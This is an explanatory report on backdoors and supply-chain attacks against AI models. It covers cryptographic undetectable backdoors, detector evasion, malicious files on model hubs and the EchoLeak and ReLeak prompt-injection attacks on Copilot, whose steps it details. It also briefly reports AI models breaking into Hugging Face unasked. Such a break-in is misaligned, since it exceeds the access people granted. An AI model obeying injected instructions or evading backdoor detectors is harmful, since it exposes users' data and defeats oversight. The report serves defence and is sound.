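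Before running a model, companies often use a compiler to translate it into efficient instructions for their hardware. The compiler may rearrange calculations into mathematically equivalent forms that round slightly differently. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that magnifies these differences until they determine whether a trigger works. The trigger succeeded no more often than chance before compilation, but every time after an unmodified compiler had processed the model. The paper also reports finding inputs that acted as triggers after compilation in 31 models that nobody had tampered with. A company that tests only the version it downloaded would miss both problems, so it should test the compiled version too.

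The last opportunity to plant hidden behaviour comes while the model is running. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. In the common 32-bit format for numbers, flipping one bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), an earlier attack called OneFlip can create a backdoor by changing a single bit of a model.

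Flipping the right bit is difficult in practice. Researchers testing another attack, *TFL* (2026), first mapped about 5.5 million vulnerable bits in their machine's memory. They then had to make the computer store the relevant weights there before flipping up to 50 bits. *ROBBIN* points out that vulnerable bits differ greatly between chips, so a backdoor that works on one device may fail on another, and that unwanted extra flips can overwhelm the intended effect. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of NVIDIA graphics processors, which many companies use to run AI models. The attack reduced models' accuracy by up to 80%, but the damage was general and did not depend on a trigger.

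### A backdoor that no amount of testing can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under a standard assumption of cryptography, a customer cannot find every backdoor by testing, however carefully they test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

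Their construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest model and generates a pair of keys.
2. It treats most of each application as a message, and a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, as a possible signature on that message.
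3. It adds a small network that uses the public key to check the signature. If the signature is invalid, the honest model's answer stands. If it is valid, the added network replaces the answer with the one the company wants.
4. For a paying applicant, the company signs the rest of the form with its secret key and writes the signature into the unimportant details.

The backdoored model differs from the honest one only on applications that contain a valid signature. To find such an application without the secret key, the bank would have to forge a signature. Suppose a random application had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid one. If the bank tested a billion random applications every second for a billion years, its chance of finding one would be about one in ten trillion. A better search method wouldn't help unless it could break the signature scheme.

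Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored version whose models no efficient tester can tell from honest ones by submitting inputs and reading the answers. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient program can reverse it. Cryptographers know how to build secure signatures from any such function. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that seeing some of the inputs that trigger it doesn't help anyone make new ones.

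### Undetectable from the weights

A bank that has the weights might recognise the signature-checking network, because the construction isn't designed to hide it. The bank still couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor, but it could refuse to use the model. Being undetectable from queries is therefore a weaker property than being undetectable from the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved the stronger property for some simple networks. In one, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never adjusts. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input reverses the sign of every output from that layer, which reverses the model's decision. Telling these numbers apart from ordinary noise would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers also use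 to design codes that should resist quantum computers. Even with the weights and all the training data, the bank couldn't efficiently detect the backdoor. To plant it, the company only needed to tamper with its random number generator.

This stronger result applies only to networks with one hidden layer, whereas developers of large models adjust all the layers during training. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Another weakness, noted in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), is that an attacker without the key can efficiently find doctored inputs that work even better than those the backdoor provides.

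Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a different backdoor for deeper networks. The backdoor is the trainer's knowledge of a secret pattern, which can be added to any input with almost no change in the output, even though the two inputs are far apart. Such pairs exist in honest models too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without the secret can find one efficiently. The backdoored weights have nearly the same probability distribution as honest weights, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which are which.

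The proof requires a random first layer that stays fixed and compresses the input. The remaining layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the theory to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its methods far from practical. The construction hides how a program works with a form of scrambling that takes a great deal of computation, and the models without backdoors used for comparison must contain scrambled programs too.

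### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The owner of a model might try to remove any backdoor without first checking for one, for example by training the model further. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

They also proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This blocks a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the input change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise the owner will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The owner can't keep increasing the noise without making the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

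Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, used another approach, based on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs, and arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as on a clock. To add *x* and *y*, one can pick a random number *u*, have the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results. Each of the three calculations has an 85% chance of being right, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

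They showed how to do something similar when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, queries the model at both, and calculates the answer at the original input by assuming that answers change linearly along the line. The defender never uses the model's own answer at that input, which the attacker may have corrupted. Repeating the process and taking the median protects against a few bad points. The method needs no access to the weights, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, although the errors do.

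The guarantee depends on the real-world relationship the model is supposed to learn. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved results for linear functions, polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no variables. Replying to an email isn't known to have any comparable structure, so the insurer can't yet use this method to clean its assistant.

Experiments on language models offer more practical methods but no guarantee. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal activity instead of its input during training, made it easier to remove backdoors from the models tested without knowing the trigger. This suggests that the failures reported in *Sleeper Agents* don't apply to every kind of retraining.

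### What detectors have achieved

The most thoroughly tested scanner for language models comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft. It requires the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. First, it gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and records what the model writes under 510 settings. Backdoored models often repeat their poisoned training examples when prompted this way. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the output and checks whether they have the effects typical of a trigger, such as making the model's answers unusually predictable. Finally, it tests the ten best candidates.

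Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and detected 36. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would do equally well about one time in twenty. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted nearly all the backdoors themselves.

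Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says that the scanner may also miss some kinds of backdoor, including those that developers insert to identify their own models.

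Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised examples in their own backdoored model. Their detector uses a second model that the defender believes is clean. They train this second model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's internal activity, then look for other prompts on which the two models differ. Because the ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model doesn't learn to imitate the backdoor.

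The method also reacts to prompts that resemble the trigger, which gives the defender a clue about where to look. Its top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoored models, on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups of prompts came first. A random order scored about 0.02 or less. Training a backdoored model to hide from the detector also weakened the backdoor, but the researchers tested only one kind of evasion. Someone still has to read the top-ranked prompts and work out what they have in common.

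Khilar's detector checks a fine-tuned model without running it. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the result with the same measurement for about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original. This comparison is essential because even two unrelated clean models produce similar token rankings. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top-ranked token was "ledger".

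In tests on two small models, the detector's top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained backdoored models with a penalty for scoring highly on the detector's measure. The detector failed on all of these models. Their backdoors still worked every time, and their ordinary accuracy didn't change. The attacker in this test knew exactly how the detector worked.

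Detectors that examine weights also tend to do worse on larger models. Khilar cites one line of research in which the score for telling poisoned add-on weights from clean ones fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme on backdoors, similarly concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when clean versions are available for comparison.

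Detecting that a trigger has just activated a backdoor is easier than finding the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading the internal activity of sleeper-agent models scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language in response to a trigger, and found internal features that almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from others. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and the features that detected a trigger didn't always control the response. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

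### Why the proofs and the experiments differ

The 2022 theorem shows that an attacker who builds a model can choose a backdoor that no efficient tester will find, but not that every backdoor is hard to find. The experiments mostly used short, fixed triggers and ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to hide the backdoor from the detector.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why it matters how an attacker plants a backdoor. If a training procedure can learn to recognise triggers from inputs the attacker has labelled as triggers or non-triggers, a defender with equally many labelled inputs from the same source could run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to teach a model a rule that is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples. A signature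 check is such a rule, so the company in the bank example has to build it into the network directly.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule both rose with the number of examples. When recovering the secret required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

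This result limits what someone can hide by poisoning data, but it doesn't provide a way to detect a backdoor. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including real triggers, and a company that has never seen the backdoor in action has no triggers to include. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness used in training or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. These attackers could, in principle, use the constructions in the theorems.

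Attackers may not need cryptography, since Khilar's penalty defeated a detector without it. A scanner's score on ordinary backdoors is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects backdoors planted by attackers who have studied it. Suppose 1% of the models that the insurer might download have a backdoor, and a scanner with no false alarms catches 88% of them. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.12%. If half the attackers know how to evade the scanner completely, it falls only to about 0.56%.

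## Surveys of public model hubs: files that run code when loaded

Code hidden in the files around a model's weights can run before the model answers any questions, and it needs no trigger, unlike a backdoor in the weights. If an employee of the insurer downloads such a model to try it out, the code can read whatever the employee can, including any finance department files they have access to.

### What happens when Python opens a pickle file

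In a computer's memory, a trained model is a set of linked objects, such as layers, settings and tables of weights. Pickle saves these objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them. When someone opens the file, Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it always takes the top item. One of the instructions takes a function and its inputs from the stack and calls the function (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*).

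A harmless file might use this instruction to call a function that turns a string of bytes back into a table of numbers. But pickle doesn't normally limit which functions a file can call, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands. The remaining instructions can still rebuild the model correctly, which leaves the user no reason to suspect anything.

Several other formats build on pickle, including the one that the machine learning library PyTorch has long used to save models. The H5 format, used by the Keras library, can carry code without pickle, because a model can include a layer that consists of an arbitrary function. A file in ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, can hold commands in its metadata, but in Casey and colleagues' attack the victim also had to run them. Safetensors, a format designed to avoid these problems, stores weights without code,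 but it can't store a model's architecture.

### Code supplied with a model

A model's weights need code that specifies how to use them, so the developer of a new architecture often has to publish Python code too. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run such code only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can exploit this: publishing an altered copy of a popular model, taking over a trusted developer's account, or tampering with the files in transit or on the user's computer.

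Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 discussions among developers. Many users thought the setting only let the library load descriptive data, and didn't realise that it let a stranger's program run.

The owner of a repository (the folder that holds a model's files) can change its code, so even a user who has read the code may get different code next time unless they have asked for one fixed version. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks in which someone takes over the old name of a deleted or transferred model. Programs that still fetch the model by that name can then run the attacker's code. Unit 42 reports that the problem affected Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, Google's Vertex AI and thousands of open-source projects.

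Many language models also come with a chat template, a short script that joins messages into a single text. The script can run other code if the program that fills in the template doesn't restrict it. Web page templates carry a related risk. If a program doesn't neutralise web code in the text it inserts, an attacker could run a script in a reader's browser. An automated checker found 56 places in Hugging Face repositories where code had this flaw.

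Some libraries decide what code to load by reading a model's configuration file, which lists the model's settings and looks harmless because it is plain text. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) describes this as a recurring problem and cites a flaw in Keras that let attackers run code through a model's custom layers despite the library's security features.

### A configuration file that could download code

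In 2026 a flaw in Transformers showed that leaving `trust_remote_code` off did not always protect the user. The library copied every entry in a model's configuration file into its own settings, including one meant only for internal use. That setting chose the code for attention, the calculation that relates tokens to each other. If its value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library could download the code there and run it. An attacker needed to publish only a model and a separate package of code, and the user would see no warning.

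The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-4372. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, rates it critical and lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. MITRE's underlying catalogue record, *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists the same versions but gives a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which is high, one level below critical.

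Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, says it affected only versions from 4.56.0, released on August 29, 2025, up to 5.2.x, and only on computers with the optional `kernels` package. This range is probably more accurate than the official one, because Pluto Security traced the dangerous behaviour to a specific change in version 4.56.0. The official record is still safe to follow when deciding whether to update, but the narrower range is better for estimating how many people were exposed.

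Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions before the fix. The `kernels` package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. These counts include repeated installations by automated systems, and a victim would still have had to load a malicious model. Pluto Security argues that `kernels` was most common on the machines most worth attacking, such as servers with graphics processors and passwords to company systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation as of May 26, 2026.

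Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, 2026, within ten days of the report. The library now ignores the dangerous entry and requires `trust_remote_code` before loading attention code from outside an official collection. But the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability only in passing, among routine fixes, and the public record appeared 81 days later. Vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads at that point.

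PyTorch had a similar flaw in 2025. It had an option that was supposed to load only a model's weights, but a specially made file could run code even with the option on. Pluto Security therefore advises companies to load models in an isolated process without access to passwords, whatever the library's settings.

### Counting risky, flagged and malicious files

A pickle file could run harmful code, but most pickle files only rebuild a model. Scanners flag files that contain something an attacker might use, and they often can't tell why it is there. To show that a file is malicious, someone has to work out what its code does. Published totals for Hugging Face differ enormously, mainly because they count different things:

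| What the survey counted | Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in formats classed as unsafe | Casey and colleagues | 22,834 files in the 4,023 most downloaded repositories, March 2024 | 13,466 (59%) |
| Repositories with custom Python code | Siddiq and colleagues | 2,107,935 repositories | 36,697 (1.7%) |
| Models with unsafe or suspicious contents | Protect AI | 1.41 million repositories, up to April 2025 | 51,700 (about 3.7%) |
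| Files found to be malicious | Casey and colleagues | 12,973 models | 14 (0.1%) |

The 59% in the first row covers formats with very different risks. Only 8,604 of the files, or 38%, were in pickle or a format built on it. Most of the others were in ONNX or in NumPy's format for tables of numbers. Casey and colleagues also chose the most popular repositories rather than a random sample, so their 2% margin of error doesn't apply to the whole hub. The figures date from 2024, when many developers were already moving to safetensors.

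Casey and colleagues describe 96% of the models as exploitable. They took 10,528 files in formats they knew how to attack, inserted harmless test code into copies of them, and found that the code ran in 10,096. Most of the failures happened because the test computer lacked a library that the model needed. The experiment shows that an attacker could make almost any of these files run malicious code, but not that anyone had done so.

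Casey and colleagues looked for files that had already been tampered with by loading 12,973 models in an isolated environment and recording what each one did to the computer. Their program flagged 86 files, and manual checks showed that 72 were harmless. Of the 14 malicious files, nine used the same code to open a connection that would let a remote attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed a boast. Casey and colleagues suspect that some of the uploaders were only trying out the technique.

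They also checked 383 randomly chosen models by hand and found no malicious files that the program had missed. The true share of missed files could still be as high as about 0.8%, or around 100 files in the whole sample. Code that waits for a certain date or a particular kind of computer might also do nothing while researchers are observing it.

Siddiq and colleagues examined custom Python code, which the earlier study did not cover. They identified repositories with such code by a label on the hub or by telltale file names, then traced which files could run while a model was loading. Across the five hubs, 67,009 of 128,487 files, about half, could do so. They searched those files for weaknesses with three code checkers and for known signs of malware with a fourth tool.

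The malware tool found matches in 2,562 Hugging Face repositories, 7% of those with custom code. But 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D graphics, and many of the rest were for signs of virtual machines. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the matches are not clear evidence of malware. The results from one of the code checkers were similarly misleading, since 78% of its findings on Hugging Face were `assert` statements, which programmers commonly use to catch their own mistakes. Another checker found problems in 1,691 repositories, most often because the custom code loaded pickle files. Loading pickle files is a more serious problem, because a user who has carefully read the Python code may still run whatever is in the pickle file.

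Custom code was more common on the other hubs, at 3.2% of repositories on OpenCSG and 4.6% on ModelScope. All 42 repositories on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab relied on it. The five hubs had about 46,000 repositories with custom code, but this total probably counts some models more than once, because OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from elsewhere in 2024. Hugging Face was the only one of the five with documented automatic scanning for malware, and none of them ran custom code in isolation.

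Protect AI sells scanning software and checks models for Hugging Face. Its total of 51,700 flagged models includes any that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is sensible for a company deciding what to block, but it means the total can't be used as a count of attacks. Protect AI also reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues". This isn't the number of malicious models either, since each flagged model had about seven issues on average and many may have been harmless.

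An earlier Protect AI scan of more than 400,000 models found 3,354 with functions that could run code. The share of flagged models rose from about 0.8% to 3.7%, but the company had meanwhile expanded its scanner to detect more formats and kinds of threat, so the increase doesn't show that attacks became more common.

### Where flagged models end up

A flagged file can do harm only if someone loads it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched other software for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026. That number is far lower than the 51,700 models Protect AI had reported nine months earlier, perhaps because the earlier total included models it considered merely suspicious.

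They found 3,757 of the models, or 22%, in code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. The models' names appeared 21,313 times in 5,040 projects. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 web applications hosted by Hugging Face. Projects that used flagged models produced 185 software packages, mostly ready-to-run bundles that others can install.

Many of these references pose little danger. Hugging Face made the model with the most references for automated testing. When the researchers kept only Python files that weren't tests, 817 projects remained, about a sixth of the original number.

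In those projects the researchers looked for code that loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem. They found 554 such places, and 553 lacked an effective safeguard by the study's criteria. In 272 the code used a loading function that offered no protection against hostile pickle files. In another 261 the programmer had left out or switched off an available protection. Leaving it out isn't always dangerous, because recent versions of PyTorch turn on the weights-only option by default. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check on where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

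The most widely used flagged model, apart from those made for testing, classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects and 82 web applications. Nguyen and colleagues once call such models "confirmed malicious artifacts", but their evidence is the scanner's label, and elsewhere they call the same models vulnerable. They acknowledge that automatic labels can be wrong and that a program may name a model without ever loading it.

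These surveys measure how much opportunity attackers have. They cannot show how many people were harmed, which would require reports from victims or investigators about who opened each file, whether its code ran and what it took or damaged. Hubs record downloads, but one person may download a model hundreds of times, and a company may download it once for thousands of employees. The surveys also miss malicious files that the hub removed before the count and models that companies share privately.

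### Models with a common ancestor

Many models on a hub are modified versions of others, so a problem in one popular model could reach many users indirectly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to build family trees linking fine-tuned models to the models they came from. The trees vary widely in size and structure, which suggests that some base models have far more descendants than others.

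Models in the same family tended to resemble each other, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more alike than either was to the parent. But this comparison was based on the models' descriptions and other recorded details. Two models with similar descriptions can still respond differently to an attack, so these results can't replace the transfer experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues found concentration on a smaller scale. Among their flagged models, 3,765 listed a parent, and these shared 530 parents, about one for every seven models. The study also found that 136 flagged models had a total of 419 fine-tuned descendants, 100 of which came from one image-recognition model. These figures describe only flagged models, so they don't show what share of all models on the hub comes from the few largest families.

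Popular model releases also seem to produce bursts of new repositories with custom code. Siddiq and colleagues counted 3,405 such repositories on Hugging Face in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and a record 4,898 in April, which they attribute to Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The only evidence is that the dates match, and Qwen3 came out on April 29, too late to explain much of that month's total.

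Hostile code and backdoors in the weights pass to fine-tuned models in different ways. Code in a pickle file runs on the computer of anyone who opens it to fine-tune the model, but it is normally missing from the new version, because saving the model writes a new file. Custom Python files are more likely to be carried over, since the fine-tuned model still needs them. The loss of pickle code may help explain why only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models had a parent that was also flagged. Another likely reason is that people who fine-tune a model choose which format to save it in.

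### Shared packages and copied code

Even a company that never downloads a suspicious model depends on the software that loads its models. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz counted 305 packages that Transformers relies on, directly or indirectly. Requests, a widely used Python package for fetching web pages, had 14, and none of the packages they examined from popular Linux projects had more than 150. The count for Transformers seems to include packages that only some users or developers need, so an ordinary installation would contain fewer.

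Each package is another place where an attacker could insert code. If every package had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 0.14% with 14 packages and about 3% with 305.

Python makes this worse because any package a program loads can read and change the data of all the others. Gao and colleagues show how a compromised package could use this access to make a model easier to attack, for example by switching off one of its defences. The package wouldn't have to steal files or contact a remote server, so security tools that monitor for such behaviour might not detect it.

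Programs can also share a flaw without sharing a package. In 2024 Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, a set of programs for running models, used pickle to read network messages. An attacker who could reach that connection could run code on the server by sending it a message, without uploading any model. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Oligo Security traced flaws in model-serving software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and several open-source projects to the same unsafe practice. Programmers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line.

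eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* lists NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular Max among the programs with the same or nearly identical code. These are rival products, and a company might well install two of them so that a flaw in one wouldn't stop its service. With this flaw, an attacker who could reach both might have broken into both, much as Heartbleed affected websites whether they used Apache or Nginx.

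Each project had to find and fix its own copy of the flaw, whereas Heartbleed could be repaired with a single release. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data. According to DigiconAsia, NVIDIA and Modular also fixed their programs, but an older version of vLLM's engine remained vulnerable. A company would not have found the connection between these programs by checking its list of installed packages, because such lists don't record where programmers copied code from.

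## Reported attacks on deployed systems and their software suppliers

Unlike surveys of model hubs, incident reports can describe what attackers did and what damage followed. They cover break-ins by security researchers, who set out to prove that a product has a flaw and then tell its maker, and by criminals seeking money. They also cover a July 2026 incident in which AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being asked to.

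### Emails that made Copilot leak company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot works much like the insurer's email assistant. When an employee asks a question, it searches the company's emails, files and chats for relevant material before answering. Only employees can use it, but the emails it searches can include messages from anyone outside the company.

In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security start-up, showed that an outsider could use such an email to steal data. They named the attack EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how it worked:

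1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions that seem to be meant for a human reader. The email never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email because it looks relevant. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote one long email that covered many subjects employees ask about, such as leave of absence.
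3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in the text it has been given and adds it to the web address of an image in its reply.
4. The employee's browser tries to display the image, which sends the address, and the information in it, to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had protections against the last two steps. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its replies, and the browser loaded images only from approved sites. The researchers found a link format that Copilot failed to remove, and an approved Microsoft service that would forward requests to any other site. EchoLeak therefore needed ordinary software flaws as well as a prompt injection.

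Ravia calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" attack on a major AI application, because the victim doesn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything. The attack works only if the victim asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. Ravia reports that Copilot did so for questions on various topics but doesn't give a success rate. The attacker could steal only what Copilot had collected for that conversation, such as earlier messages and retrieved files, not the whole mailbox at once.

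Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so one fix could protect every customer.

Aim Labs knew of no customers who had suffered an attack. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not obtained sensitive user data. Customers would have found this hard to check because the email could include an instruction never to mention it, so an employee might have seen nothing unusual in Copilot's reply.

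On December 3, 2026, the same team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, announced three more ways to steal data from Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, all three start with an email that the victim doesn't have to open. Each gets the data out differently, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the methods as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. Microsoft's documentation described the sandbox, an isolated area for running code, as blocking outgoing traffic, but the block failed.

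Microsoft closed the three routes on September 17, November 11 and November 15, before the researchers published. Cato Networks knew of no attacks on customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

That judgement is fair about the prompt injection itself, since a stranger's email could still direct the model 18 months later. Blocking the ways to send data out makes an attack harder, because an injected instruction can't leak data without one. But an assistant that can show images, save files and run code has many possible ways to send data out, and Microsoft has to block them all.

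### Web pages that tell agents to pay

EchoLeak and ReLeak were demonstrations. In 2026 security researchers found public web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents to make payments. Someone other than the researchers had written these instructions, so the pages are better evidence than the demonstrations that people have started to try prompt injection for profit.

The attack works only if an agent browsing the web for its user visits the page, follows the hidden text, has access to a means of payment, and pays without asking the user first. Suppose that one in 50 visiting agents could pay without asking and that the injection worked on 3% of those, close to the average success rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The page would then produce about six payments per 10,000 agent visits. That is a low rate, but a web page costs very little to run.

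To show that such a page caused someone to lose money, investigators would need a record of a payment and evidence that an agent made it because of the hidden text. The victim might see only an unfamiliar charge and assume that someone had stolen their card number. Some of the pages could also be tests or jokes, since anyone who runs a website can add hidden text to it.

### Compromised packages

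Criminals have a longer record of attacking the software around models. Most Python programmers install packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection that anyone can upload to. Three attacks on popular machine learning packages began in different ways, but all delivered malicious code through the victims' normal installation process.

The first, in December 2022, affected people who installed the "nightly" version of PyTorch, an experimental build that includes the latest changes. This build needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI. The installation program gave PyPI priority, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and December 30 could receive the uploaded package instead.

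When a program loaded the false package, the package sent an outside server information about the computer, including the secret keys that programmers use to log in to other machines. PyTorch's developers warned users to uninstall it, renamed the genuine package and reserved the new name on PyPI. The attack did not affect the stable version of PyTorch. Someone who claimed to be behind the package said that it was security research and that they had deleted the data. The people affected had not agreed to take part in any research, and they still had to replace their keys because they could not verify the deletion.

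In December 2024 an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images. An automated system built each release of the package. The attacker submitted a proposed change whose name contained a command, and the system ran it. This let the attacker insert a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The malicious code was added during the build, so it did not appear in the project's public source code.

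Users noticed that their processors were working unusually hard. The first malicious version was available for about 12 hours before the maintainers removed it and published a clean release. Two days later the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions directly to PyPI, probably with a publishing credential that had been stolen in the first attack and still worked.

The attack on LiteLLM was potentially more serious for companies that use language models. LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many providers' models through a single interface, so the computers that run it often hold access keys for several providers. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that searched for keys and passwords and sent them back. LiteLLM's developers traced the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner they used in their automated build process. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy.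 A programmer discovered the malicious code in LiteLLM after a bug in it made a computer start so many processes that it crashed.

A company might use three AI providers so that a problem at one wouldn't stop its work. If it reached all three through LiteLLM, the same malicious package could have stolen its keys to all of them. PyPI and the maintainers could remove the malicious versions, but they couldn't recover the stolen keys or tell from the download figures who had used those versions.

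### Why downloads don't equal victims

Also in 2026, a malicious repository on Hugging Face impersonated OpenAI. News reports said it was downloaded about 244,000 times. It would be one of the largest attacks of this kind if each download meant a victim, but the true number of victims could be far smaller.

A malicious file can have more downloads than victims. Automated systems often download the same model every time they test or restart a program, and security companies and researchers download suspicious files to study them. An attacker can also write a script that downloads a repository thousands of times to make it look popular, and attackers who exploit people's trust in a famous name have an obvious reason to do this. Some people who download a file never open it, and others open it on a computer where the malicious code doesn't work or antivirus software stops it.

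If scripts accounted for 90% of the 244,000 downloads, people made the other 24,400. If each person downloaded the repository twice, there were 12,200 people. If half of them ran the code and it worked on a third of their computers, it had about 2,000 victims. These fractions are invented, and changing them within reasonable limits could easily raise or lower the answer tenfold.

Downloads can also understate the damage, since one set of stolen credentials may expose thousands of customers.

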